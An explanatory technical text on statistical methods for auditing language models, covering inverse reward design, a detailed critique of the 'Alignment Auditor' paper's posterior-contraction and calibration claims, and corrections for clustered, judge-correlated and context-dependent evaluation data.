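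A written reward function can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a robot's reward with grass and dirt paths in mind and forgets about lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment, and infers what the designer probably wanted. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour there get the same likelihood. Since the training environment has no lava, the posterior on the lava weight stays as wide as the prior, and a robot that plans for bad cases avoids lava.

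The width of the posterior depends on a parameter β, which represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, β acts as a number of imaginary demonstrations, so setting it to 50 treats one written reward like 50 observed runs. Whoever chooses β therefore also decides how much the written reward counts as evidence.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extend the idea to several rewards. The designer writes a separate reward θ̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ, and the method combines them:

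P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ).

In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people finished 51% faster on average when they designed a separate reward for each environment than when they designed one for all of them. The results also lost 70% less reward in new environments. The formula assumes that the written rewards are conditionally independent given the true one, which Ratner and colleagues call a reasonable simplification. But one person writes them all, so if that person misunderstands how the robot weighs distance against safety, the same mistake appears in every reward and the formula counts it n times. In both reward-design methods, the inferred weights describe what the designer wants, which may differ from the finished system's hidden objective.

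### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. (*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, by Cai, Yuan and colleagues, had earlier used a variational method to train models on human feedback.) To create models with a known training objective, Bou, Patel and colleagues first trained baseline models with reinforcement learning against a classifier that scores text for toxicity. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baselines gave toxic continuations between 12% and 26% of the time. After training, most models did so at most 2% of the time.

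In the next part of the audit, the researchers tried to recover the objective from text alone. For each prompt, they collected one short continuation from the detoxified model and one from the baseline. They turned each text into a list of features by averaging internal states of the language model, and kept these features fixed. The reward is linear in the features, the prior on each weight is normal with mean zero, and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry, with the detoxified continuation as the preferred one. A mean-field Gaussian approximates the posterior. The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

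The label records which model wrote which text, not a comparison of the texts by either model. The weights therefore describe whatever distinguishes the detoxified model's writing from the baseline's, including toxicity and any change in length or style that the training happened to cause. All the pairs for a given model come from the same two versions of it, so a quirk of that training run would recur throughout the data, and the posterior would count each occurrence as independent evidence.

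The recovered reward ranked the detoxified continuation higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many pairs probably contained two harmless texts, which would limit how well any measure of toxicity could do. The 8B reward was much better than the 1B reward at classifying single texts as toxic or not. It scored a randomly chosen non-toxic text above a randomly chosen toxic one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for the 1B reward. In a second experiment, on helpfulness, pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both models.

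### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues mainly claim that the posterior contracts from round to round and that this shows ambiguity is falling. They measure contraction by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a mean-field posterior is the sum of the log variances. The log-determinant fell in every round. They propose that an increase would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

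However, this measure has to fall whatever the data. For a mean-field fit that has converged, the variance of weight j satisfies

1/σⱼ² = 1/σ₀² + Σᵢ cᵢ(Δφᵢⱼ)²,

where σ₀² is the prior variance and cᵢ is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the fitted distribution. (This sets the temperature in their likelihood to 1.) The terms in the sum are never negative, so no variance can rise. Contradictory answers cannot make the posterior expand, although an optimiser that stops too early might. Random answers even speed up contraction, because they keep the probabilities near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. If the assistant in the running example had been cautious in 50 answers out of 100, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.20 instead of 0.21.

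Bou and colleagues also compare the five rounds with a single round on the 1B model. The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one, while pairwise accuracy was almost the same, at 75.2% and 76.0%. They conclude that sequential updating makes the reward far more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior regardless of the order of the judgements or the number of batches, because the posterior is proportional to the product of the prior and all the likelihoods. The gap in log-determinant must come from different data or from the approximation.

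In the simplest case, splitting the data does not explain why precision increases more over five rounds than in one. If the likelihood is normal, each cᵢ is a constant, so the sum in the formula is the same whether the terms are added all at once or in fifths. (The means can change, because each round discards the correlations found in the previous one.) With Bradley–Terry choices, cᵢ depends on the current fit, so splitting can have some effect. The internal states of the 1B model have 2,048 components. Assuming one weight per component and a prior variance of 1, the log-determinants give an average precision gain per weight of about 0.10 in the single round and 0.55 over five. For splitting alone to cause this difference, the same pairs would have to supply more than five times as much curvature when fitted in fifths.

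A simpler explanation is that the single-round fit used only one-fifth of the pairs. Under the same assumptions, and with equal information about every weight, five times as much data would change −196 to about −830, close to −897. The accuracies fit this explanation less well. Bou and colleagues report that pairwise accuracy increased over the rounds, so a fit to one-fifth of the data should have been less accurate than the final one, but it was slightly more accurate. The five-round fit also ran for 15,000 optimisation steps in total and the single-round fit for 3,000, so incomplete optimisation could account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would use the same pairs and run both fits until the variances stopped changing. None of these explanations implies that dividing the data into rounds removes ambiguity.

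The log-determinant is also a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because it adds up over weights. Bou and colleagues take the 8B model's value of −1,285 as a sign of better identifiability, but that model's internal states have 4,096 components. If the prior variance was 1, the typical posterior standard deviation of a weight is about 0.85 in the 8B model and 0.80 in the 1B model. The posterior would then be slightly wider per weight in the larger model, and the typical weight in both models would be nearly as uncertain as before the audit.

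Even an exact log-determinant can fall without limit while one direction stays completely undetermined. In the hotel example, it falls from 0 to −3.7 after 100 comparisons and to about −6 after 1,000, entirely because the comparisons narrow the estimate of the sum of the weights. Checking each direction separately is a better test, but it requires the correlations that a mean-field fit discards. A Laplace approximation would provide them and show which directions the pairs had left no more certain than under the prior. This would be feasible on an ordinary computer, since a full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has about four million entries.

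### Calibration

The reported probabilities need a similar check. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Bou and colleagues report a pairwise Brier score of 0.053 for the 1B model, but the reward misranks 24.8% of pairs. In a misranked pair, the model gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so the squared error is at least 0.25. Those pairs alone would add at least 0.062 to the average, which is already more than the reported score. The Brier score and the accuracy therefore cannot come from the same probabilities and outcomes.

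The likely reason is recalibration. Before computing the score, Bou and colleagues apply Platt scaling, which multiplies the predicted log-odds by a fitted slope, adds a fitted constant and converts the result back into a probability. A positive slope alone changes how confident the predictions are but leaves every misranked pair misranked. The constant can correct some of these pairs by moving their predicted probabilities across one-half. In a comparison of two texts, though, a constant favours whichever text comes first, so it could raise the score on a data set that usually lists the detoxified text first. If the recalibration had no constant, the score must have used different outcomes.

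The recalibrated Brier score does not show that the posterior's own probabilities are reliable, and some evidence suggests they are overconfident. The median entropy of the pairwise predictions fell from about 0.2 in the first round, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence, to nearly zero in the last three. Bou and colleagues interpret this drop as reduced ambiguity, but the total error rate was 25%. If the near-certain half of the predictions were all correct, the other half were no better than coin flips. Otherwise, some of the near-certain predictions were wrong. An auditor should publish the Brier score of the raw probabilities alongside the recalibrated one.

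### Unusual inputs and retraining

The posterior may still help flag inputs on which the reward is unreliable. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to pick out the resulting texts. They measured how often a text from an altered prompt scored higher than one from an unaltered prompt, where chance is 50%. The rate was 55–58% for the toxicity classifier, 63–71% for the posterior mean of the reward, and 86–88% for its posterior variance.

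This result is useful, but the variance may only measure how unusual a text is. For a linear reward with a mean-field posterior, the variance for a text is Σⱼσⱼ²φⱼ². If the weights have similar variances and the features are standardised, this is close to the squared distance between the text and the average training text. That would also explain why Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data. Measuring that distance, without a posterior, might find the marked texts just as well. A keyword that was common in the detoxified model's texts from the start would be harder to catch, because it would have received a weight and would not look unusual.

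Finally, they retrained the baseline using the posterior mean as its reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the posteriors from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text and, averaged over five runs, became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original classifier. This result is stronger evidence than the log-determinant because it shows the recovered reward works as a training target.

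This result doesn't show that a narrower posterior caused the improvement, because the retraining used only the posterior mean, and later means were based on more pairs. Many other weights might lower toxicity equally well in this setting. Bou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive, and that they tested fairly small models against a classifier instead of human judgement.

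## Judgements that come in groups

In the running example, accounting for the dependence between answers to the same template leaves the estimate of θ at 0.85 but almost doubles its standard error.

Judgements can share causes other than a template. A paraphrasing tool turns one seed prompt into many near-copies. Repeated samples use exactly the same prompt. Several comparisons may include the same item, such as one unusually good answer. If a single language model judges all the answers, its tendencies affect every judgement. A group of judgements that share a cause is a cluster, and the intra-cluster correlation ρ is the correlation between two judgements from the same cluster.

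### The design effect

Suppose that every judgement has variance σ² and that clusters contain m judgements each. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each covariance is ρσ², so the variance of the total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Different clusters are independent, so their variances add. Grouping therefore multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of judgements divided by the design effect. With ρ = 0 every judgement counts fully, and with ρ = 1 each cluster counts as one judgement.

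A small correlation does little harm in small clusters. With two judgements per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is only 1.1, but with 1,000 judgements per cluster, even ρ = 0.01 gives a design effect of 11.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks with ones that allow for clusters. The last column of the table gives the correlation within clusters implied by the ratio of the two errors, assuming the clusters in each benchmark are the same size.

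| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Questions per cluster | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask questions about passages, yet their correlations differ widely. An auditor should therefore estimate ρ from the evaluation itself rather than use the value from a similar one.

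Correlated judgements can be hard to notice in a large data set. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had five language models judge each other's answers against written lists of values. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties to 24,000 comparisons, which came from only 1,000 scenarios. The model treats the comparisons as independent, but each judge assessed several criteria in one prompt and saw each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge contradicted itself, the researchers recorded both results as ties, which makes the two records dependent. With 24 comparisons per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons from the same scenario, the 24,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 7,300 independent ones.

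### Clustered variance for reward weights

With several weights, the auditor needs a version of the design effect that takes the features into account. It starts from the gradient of the log-likelihood. In large samples, the error in the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately

θ̂ − θ ≈ I⁻¹ · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)Δφᵢ,

where I is the Fisher information. If the judgements are independent and the model is correct, the variance of the sum is I itself. The variance of the estimate is then I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹, or simply I⁻¹, as in the ordinary standard error.

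When judgements come in clusters, the auditor first adds up the terms within each cluster c to get a total g_c, then uses those totals to estimate the variance of the sum:

Var(θ̂) ≈ I⁻¹ · (Σ_c g_c g_cᵀ) · I⁻¹.

Statisticians call this a sandwich variance, because two copies of I⁻¹ enclose the part that comes from the data. The product g_c g_cᵀ includes a cross term for every pair of judgements in the cluster, and these terms are mostly positive when the errors in a cluster tend to be in the same direction. Miller's formula for the standard error of an average score has the same structure.

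This method works even if ρ is unknown or varies between clusters, but it needs a fair number of independent clusters. When groups are nested, the auditor should cluster by the outermost one. For example, if the auditor samples each wording of a template five times, clustering by template also accounts for the correlation between those five samples.

### The running example, corrected

At the estimate of 0.85, the model predicts seven cautious answers per template. The actual counts differ from seven by 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −4 and −5. These differences are the totals g_c, and their squares add up to 78. If the answers were independent, the expected sum would be about 21, which is the Fisher information.

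The clustered variance is therefore 78/21² = 0.177, and the standard error is 0.42 instead of 0.22. The design effect is 78/21 = 3.7. Since m is 10, ρ is 2.7/9 = 0.30, close to the value for MGSM. The 100 judgements carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the 95% interval for θ is 0.02 to 1.67.

That interval is still too narrow because there are only ten clusters. The overall share of 70% comes from the same ten templates, so their counts lie closer to it than they would to the true share. Multiplying the variance by 10/9 corrects for this and raises the standard error to 0.44. The variance is also uncertain, since it is based on ten totals and the last two templates contribute 41 of the 78. A t distribution with nine degrees of freedom allows for this by widening the interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors on each side. The interval becomes −0.16 to 1.85, or an average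 share of cautious answers between 46% and 86%.

The sign of θ is therefore no longer settled, although the ordinary interval, 0.42 to 1.27, appeared to rule out any lean towards directness. A standard t interval for the mean of the ten template shares leads to the same conclusion, since it runs from 49% to 91% and also includes one half.

Writing more paraphrases of each template would barely help. With J templates of m wordings each, the effective sample size is Jm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). As m grows, this approaches J/ρ, which is 10/0.3 ≈ 33 in the example. A hundred wordings of each template would give 1,000 judgements but an effective sample size of only about 33. Using 100 unrelated templates once each would give an effective sample size of 100.

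### More templates or more wordings

New templates usually cost more than new wordings. Let C be the cost of setting up a template and c the cost of each judgement. A design with J templates of m wordings costs J(C + cm), and its variance is proportional to (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(Jm). Multiplying the two removes J, and the best m for any budget minimises the product. Apart from terms that do not depend on m, the product is C(1 − ρ)/m + cρm, which is smallest when

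m = √((C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose that a template costs $2 to write and check, and that each answer costs $0.50 to collect and label. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives m = √(4 × 2.33), or about three wordings per template. The original design of ten templates with ten wordings each costs $70. The same $70 would buy 20 templates with three wordings each. That design produces only 60 judgements, but they are worth 37.5 independent ones instead of 27. The standard error would also be more reliable, because it would be estimated from 20 clusters instead of ten.

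When collecting answers takes almost no resources, the formula gives many wordings per template, but the limit of J/ρ still applies. The auditor can estimate ρ from a small pilot, although an estimate from a handful of templates will be rough.

### Features that vary within a template

Grouping does not always reduce precision. Suppose that the auditor scores each answer for caution on a numerical scale and wants to know whether mentioning a doctor's advice in the prompt changes the score. In a linear model with equal clusters, grouping multiplies the variance of the feature's weight by

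1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ,

where ρₓ is the correlation between the feature's values for two prompts from the same template. The estimated weight depends on products of feature values and errors, so two judgements affect each other's contribution only if both their features and their errors are correlated.

If all ten wordings of five templates mention a doctor and none of the wordings of the other five do, ρₓ is 1 and, with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. If the auditor chooses the wordings at random, ρₓ is about 0 and grouping makes no difference on average. If exactly five wordings of every template mention a doctor, ρₓ is −1/9 and the factor is 0.7 for the same ρ. Grouping then improves the estimate, because whatever makes a template's answers unusually cautious affects prompts with and without a doctor equally and cancels out when they are compared. In Bradley–Terry models this formula is only a guide,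 but the sandwich variance accounts for how the features are arranged.

To compare two assistants on the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question. In his example, the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing the scores this way reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of one half.

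### Average weights and within-template weights

In a linear model, clustering affects only the uncertainty. In a logistic model such as Bradley–Terry, it also changes what an ordinary fit estimates. Suppose the log-odds of caution in a given template are θ_w plus a template effect drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Then θ_w is the weight in a typical template, but an ordinary fit to all the answers estimates an average weight, the log-odds of the overall share of cautious answers.

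The average weight is closer to zero because the logistic curve flattens at the extremes. Raising a template's log-odds from 2 to 4 increases the probability of caution by 10 percentage points, but lowering them from 2 to 0 reduces it by 38. A standard approximation, which Scott Zeger and colleagues published in 1988, is

average weight ≈ θ_w / √(1 + 0.346τ²).

In the running example, θ_w = 1.23 and τ = 1.6 reproduce the overall share of 70% and the correlation of 0.30. The assistant is therefore cautious 77% of the time in a typical template, but 70% of the time overall. The approximation gives an average weight of 0.89, slightly above the exact 0.85.

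Other weights also shrink by a factor of about 1.37. If mentioning a doctor raises the log-odds by 1 within every template, an ordinary fit will estimate the effect at about 0.73. Unmodelled differences between templates act much like a larger β. They make the choices look noisier and shrink all the weights together, so ratios such as the price of a sea view change little. Clustering the standard errors doesn't remove the shrinkage, because the ordinary fit estimates a different quantity from the within-template weight.

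An auditor needs the average weight to predict how often the assistant will be cautious across many kinds of request, and the within-template weight to predict how it will respond when someone changes one detail of a given request. Two audits of the same assistant could therefore report 0.73 and 1 for the same feature without contradicting each other.

### Choosing a method

The cluster bootstrap is an alternative to the sandwich formula. The auditor draws ten templates at random with replacement, keeps all the answers from each, refits the model and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the estimates measures their uncertainty. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole clusters this way. Resampling individual answers would break up the templates and reproduce the standard error that is too small. The bootstrap is convenient for quantities without a simple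 formula, such as ratios of weights, but with ten templates it has the same weakness as the uncorrected sandwich variance.

Hierarchical models describe the variation between clusters directly. One version gives each template a normally distributed effect on the log-odds, as above. The beta-binomial model instead gives each template its own probability of caution, drawn from a beta distribution. Fitting either model pulls each template's estimate towards the overall average. With an average of 70% and ρ = 0.3, the beta-binomial model raises the estimate for the last template from 20% to 29% and lowers the estimates for the three unanimous templates from 100% to 94%, so no template has an infinite weight.

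A hierarchical model also predicts behaviour on templates the auditor hasn't written. With θ_w = 1.23 and τ = 1.6, the assistant would answer directly more often than not in about 22% of new templates. A clustered standard error can't provide this figure, because it describes only the uncertainty in the average. However, the prediction depends on an assumption about the shape of the variation between templates, which ten templates can hardly test.

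Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual intervals in large samples.) For each of 100 true success rates, they generated 200 data sets of each size and measured each interval's coverage, or how often it contained the true rate. In the small clustered evaluations, ordinary and clustered intervals both had too little coverage. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size.

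Those simulations favoured the Bayesian model because they drew the data from the model's own prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched priors, and Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the intervals based on the central limit theorem. Correlation within clusters was also higher in the main simulation than in the running example, with an average ρ of about 0.6. The study's clustered intervals used the plain formula, without the small-sample corrections that widened the interval for the running example. The study therefore supports modelling the clusters when there are few of them, but does not show how well the corrected intervals would perform.

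The quickest way to correct a Bayesian analysis for correlated judgements is to down-weight the likelihood by dividing the log-likelihood by the design effect before adding the log prior. In the running example, this is equivalent to entering 18.8 cautious answers out of 26.9. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mode is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.38, and the probability that θ is positive falls from over 99.9% to about 97%.

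Dividing by a single number treats all the weights alike. In a model with several features, the factor of 3.7 may be right for a feature that is constant within templates, but it would greatly overstate the uncertainty about one that varies evenly within them. Down-weighting is therefore best used only in models that have one weight or whose features all vary in the same way.

The table compares 95% ranges for the average share of cautious answers. The beta-binomial row uses a uniform prior for the average and a gamma prior for the similarity of the clusters, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend in their code.

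| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 60% to 78% |
| Clustered standard error, uncorrected | 51% to 84% |
| Clustered standard error, ten-cluster correction and t distribution | 46% to 86% |
| Beta-binomial model | 49% to 84% |
| Down-weighted likelihood with a standard normal prior | 49% to 81% |

The four methods that allow for clusters differ from each other by a few percentage points, which is enough to determine whether the range includes one half. All four differ far more from ordinary maximum likelihood. An auditor should not choose among the four based on whether the lower end of the range is above or below one half.

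### Repeated answers and rare harms

Repeated samples of one prompt are the simplest clusters. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of each answer. Sampling every question K times divides only the part from randomness by K. In his example, the model's probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two samples per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The design effect with ρ = 1/3 gives the same reductions.

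If the answer is a single token and its probability is visible, the auditor can use the probability itself and remove the second part of the variance without sampling. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove it. In his example, a temperature of zero makes each question's success probability either 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

Repeated sampling can also make it unclear what an evaluation has counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, so this rate may differ from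 the rate per response, which is what users experience.

Kaur argues that nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures, because the card reports how many prompts had a problem, not how many responses did. If each of the four problem prompts produced between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts produced none, the rate would be between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card also says that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which is an example of intra-cluster correlation. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have let readers calculate the rate and taken no extra effort.

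Clustering matters most for clean results. If 1% of responses are harmful, 300 independent prompts have about a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. If the prompts instead come from 30 templates of ten, with ρ = 0.3, a beta-binomial model puts that chance at 27%, because the harmful responses are concentrated in a few templates that the evaluation may have missed. Dividing 300 by the design effect of 3.7 and treating the result as 81 independent prompts gives 44%, which is too high.

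Kaur explains that the shortcut is only a heuristic because the design effect describes a variance, while the probability of seeing no harm depends on the whole distribution. Her reporting template asks evaluators for the number of generations per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size and an interval from a model that includes the clustering. In a preliminary review of nine frontier-model disclosures, she found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and she found that none of the disclosures gave information about dependence.

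### Rankings split into pairs

When an auditor splits a ranking into pairs, the ranking is the cluster, and the auditor can calculate the dependence instead of estimating it.

Suppose that the K answers have equal rewards, so that every order is equally likely. The gradient of the split likelihood is the sum over answers of features times wins, minus its expected value. The numbers of wins are 0 to K − 1 in random order, so the variance of this sum is (K + 1)/3 times what the independent-pairs calculation assumes, whatever the features. With K = 2 there is only one pair, and the factor is 1. With K = 9 the factor is 3.3, so the 36 pairs in the ranking carry as much information as about 11 independent pairs. An auditor who treats all 36 as independent will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.8.

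Zhu and colleagues derive the correct large-sample variance of the estimate made by splitting rankings into pairs. It is a sandwich variance with one cluster per ranking, and it holds for any rewards. If the rewards are equal, splitting raises the true variance by 4% for three answers and 14% for nine, compared with fitting the full ranking. This loss of precision is modest, and the false standard error is the larger problem. To correct it, software that already splits rankings needs only to cluster the pairs by ranking.

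For small samples, their theory seems to favour splitting, because their error bound for the full likelihood grows with K² while the bound for the split version has no such factor. They think this difference probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real advantage of splitting.

### Errors that judges share

Many auditors use language models as judges to label answers or choose between them, and add more judges to make the labels more reliable. The judges' votes on one item form a cluster. If their errors are correlated, the design effect applies with m equal to the number of judges.

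Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine larger models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

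More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers made little difference, as their average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models.

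Every judge is more likely to get hard questions wrong, so both studies tested whether difficulty explained the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair, and the correlation between frontier judges stayed at 0.47. That adjustment may miss questions that are hard only for the strongest models. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among humans. On one data set, the panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges, and difficulty explained at most about a seventh of the gap. Some of the shared "errors" may still be consistent readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators happened to reject.

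Kohli concludes that no panel of current models could have an effective sample size above about 2.6 judges, since n/(1 + (n − 1) × 0.39) approaches 1/0.39 as n grows. This limit assumes that every new judge is as correlated with the panel as its existing members are with each other. Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07, and that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective sample size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-judge panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Effective sample size measures how far averaging reduces variance, and adding weaker judges can increase it while making the majority less accurate.

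Ignoring the correlation can change an audit's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of their data and tested whether the judges favoured the better answers. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the ten votes on each pair as separate evidence, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. In two other categories, the choice of test changed the result at most 2% of the time. An auditor who fits reward weights to such votes should likewise cluster them by item, or by template if items share templates.

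An evaluation with a single judge is harder to handle because all the judgements form one cluster, and no formula can estimate the variation between judges from a sample of one. If the judge mistakes length for caution, the error affects every label in the same direction. Clustering by template will not reveal this error, but comparing the judge's labels with human labels for a random sample of answers can.

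Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use such a sample to correct the judge. They model the judge's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features, such as the answer's length and sentiment. Each weight measures a systematic difference between the judge and people, and has a standard error. Subtracting these differences improved agreement with human ratings for six judges on two benchmarks. The method cannot correct for unmeasured features.

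Chang and colleagues work without human labels. They give each judge its own weights on several latent aspects of an answer, so judges can interpret a value such as kindness differently. This handles disagreement between judges, but a habit they all share would still look like a property of the answers.

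## Judgements that depend on earlier ones

If an auditor asks each question in a new conversation, one answer cannot affect the next. Asking all the questions in one conversation uses fewer resources, but the assistant's earlier answers stay in its context and can change its later ones. This can bias the estimated weights and make their standard errors too small.

### Answers in a sequence

The simplest model of a sequence is first-order autocorrelation. Each answer has correlation r with the one before it, r² with the one before that, and so on. In a long series, these correlations multiply the variance of the average by

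1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r),

so n judgements are worth n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, 100 judgements are worth 33.

If an assistant is cautious 70% of the time and r = 0.5, it is cautious 85% of the time after a cautious answer and 35% after a direct one. If the 100 answers in the running example had come from one such conversation, the standard error of θ would be 0.38 instead of 0.22, and the 95% interval would run from 0.11 to 1.59, even without allowing for the templates. When r is negative, the answers tend to alternate, which makes the average more precise. At r = −0.2, 100 judgements give as precise an average as 150 independent ones.

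The formula assumes that the influence of old answers fades. At r = 0.5, answers ten places apart have a correlation of only 0.001. But a language model has the whole conversation in its context, so its first answer may matter as much as its latest. If the chance of a cautious answer is always halfway between 70% and the share of cautious answers so far, 100 judgements are worth only 19 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 134, compared with 333 under the formula at r = 0.5.

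### How much earlier answers matter

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 language models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The models saw each test question either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history shifted the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided turns in the conversation made no difference. These results seem to fit a model in which all earlier answers count better than one in which only the last answer counts.

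The effect was about twice as large for questions on which a model was already uncertain. This complicates an audit, because choices near even odds also carry the most information about the weights.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards the earlier answers, but the average score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a shift away from them. The size is also uncertain. About 7% of the responses could not be read as a yes or a no, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the standardised effect falls from 0.17 to 0.025.

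Either sign of r is plausible. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the recorded outcomes of earlier cases separately from their facts, and found that outcomes and facts pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. It also cites a 2024 study in which models gave documents lower scores after judging highly relevant ones. An auditor should therefore estimate r from the answers rather than assume it is positive.

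In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied a related shortcut, in which a model judges many items in a single prompt. They had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes to the prompt did. In larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, reshuffling changed 6–15%. The study did not include frontier models.

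These changes are hard to notice. The models' rankings matched human labels about as well when they judged items in batches as when they judged them one at a time, because some verdicts moved up and others down. A model can also be confident in both of two conflicting verdicts. One model gave a 97% probability that a student's answer was correct when it saw the answer alone, but in one of the batches it was nearly certain that the same answer was only partly correct. Xie and Alanwar explain that a small influence on a model's underlying scores can change many decisions. If the threshold lies at the median score, context that accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores flips 4.5% of the decisions.

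Adjusting the effective sample size cannot fully correct for this, because batching also shifts the verdicts systematically. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches disagreed with the verdict from judging the item alone in 8–18% of cases. On star ratings, an easier task, reshuffling changed only 3–4% of decisions.

Unrelated context may do less harm. Mazeika and colleagues placed preference questions inside long software-engineering logs and found that the estimated utilities barely changed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the amount of retained context, about 201 kilobytes after 299 questions, as a proxy for dependence. Temkit found no difference between five turns and fifty, so measuring the shift in judgements directly is probably better.

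### Putting the previous answer into the model

An auditor who already has a sequence of answers can add the influence of history to the choice model. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) describes autoregressive logistic models, in which the probability of each outcome depends on earlier outcomes. For the running example, write yₜ = 1 if answer t is cautious and −1 if it is direct. The model is then

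log-odds of caution at t = θ + η·yₜ₋₁,

where η is the strength of the influence. The likelihood is still a product with one factor per answer, because each answer depends only on earlier ones. Ordinary logistic regression can therefore fit the model, with the previous answer as an extra feature.

If the assistant is cautious 85% of the time after a cautious answer and 35% after a direct one, the log-odds of caution are 1.73 and −0.62. Half their sum gives θ = 0.56, and half their difference gives η = 1.18. A fit without η would give θ = 0.85, because it would count the assistant's tendency to repeat itself as a preference for caution.

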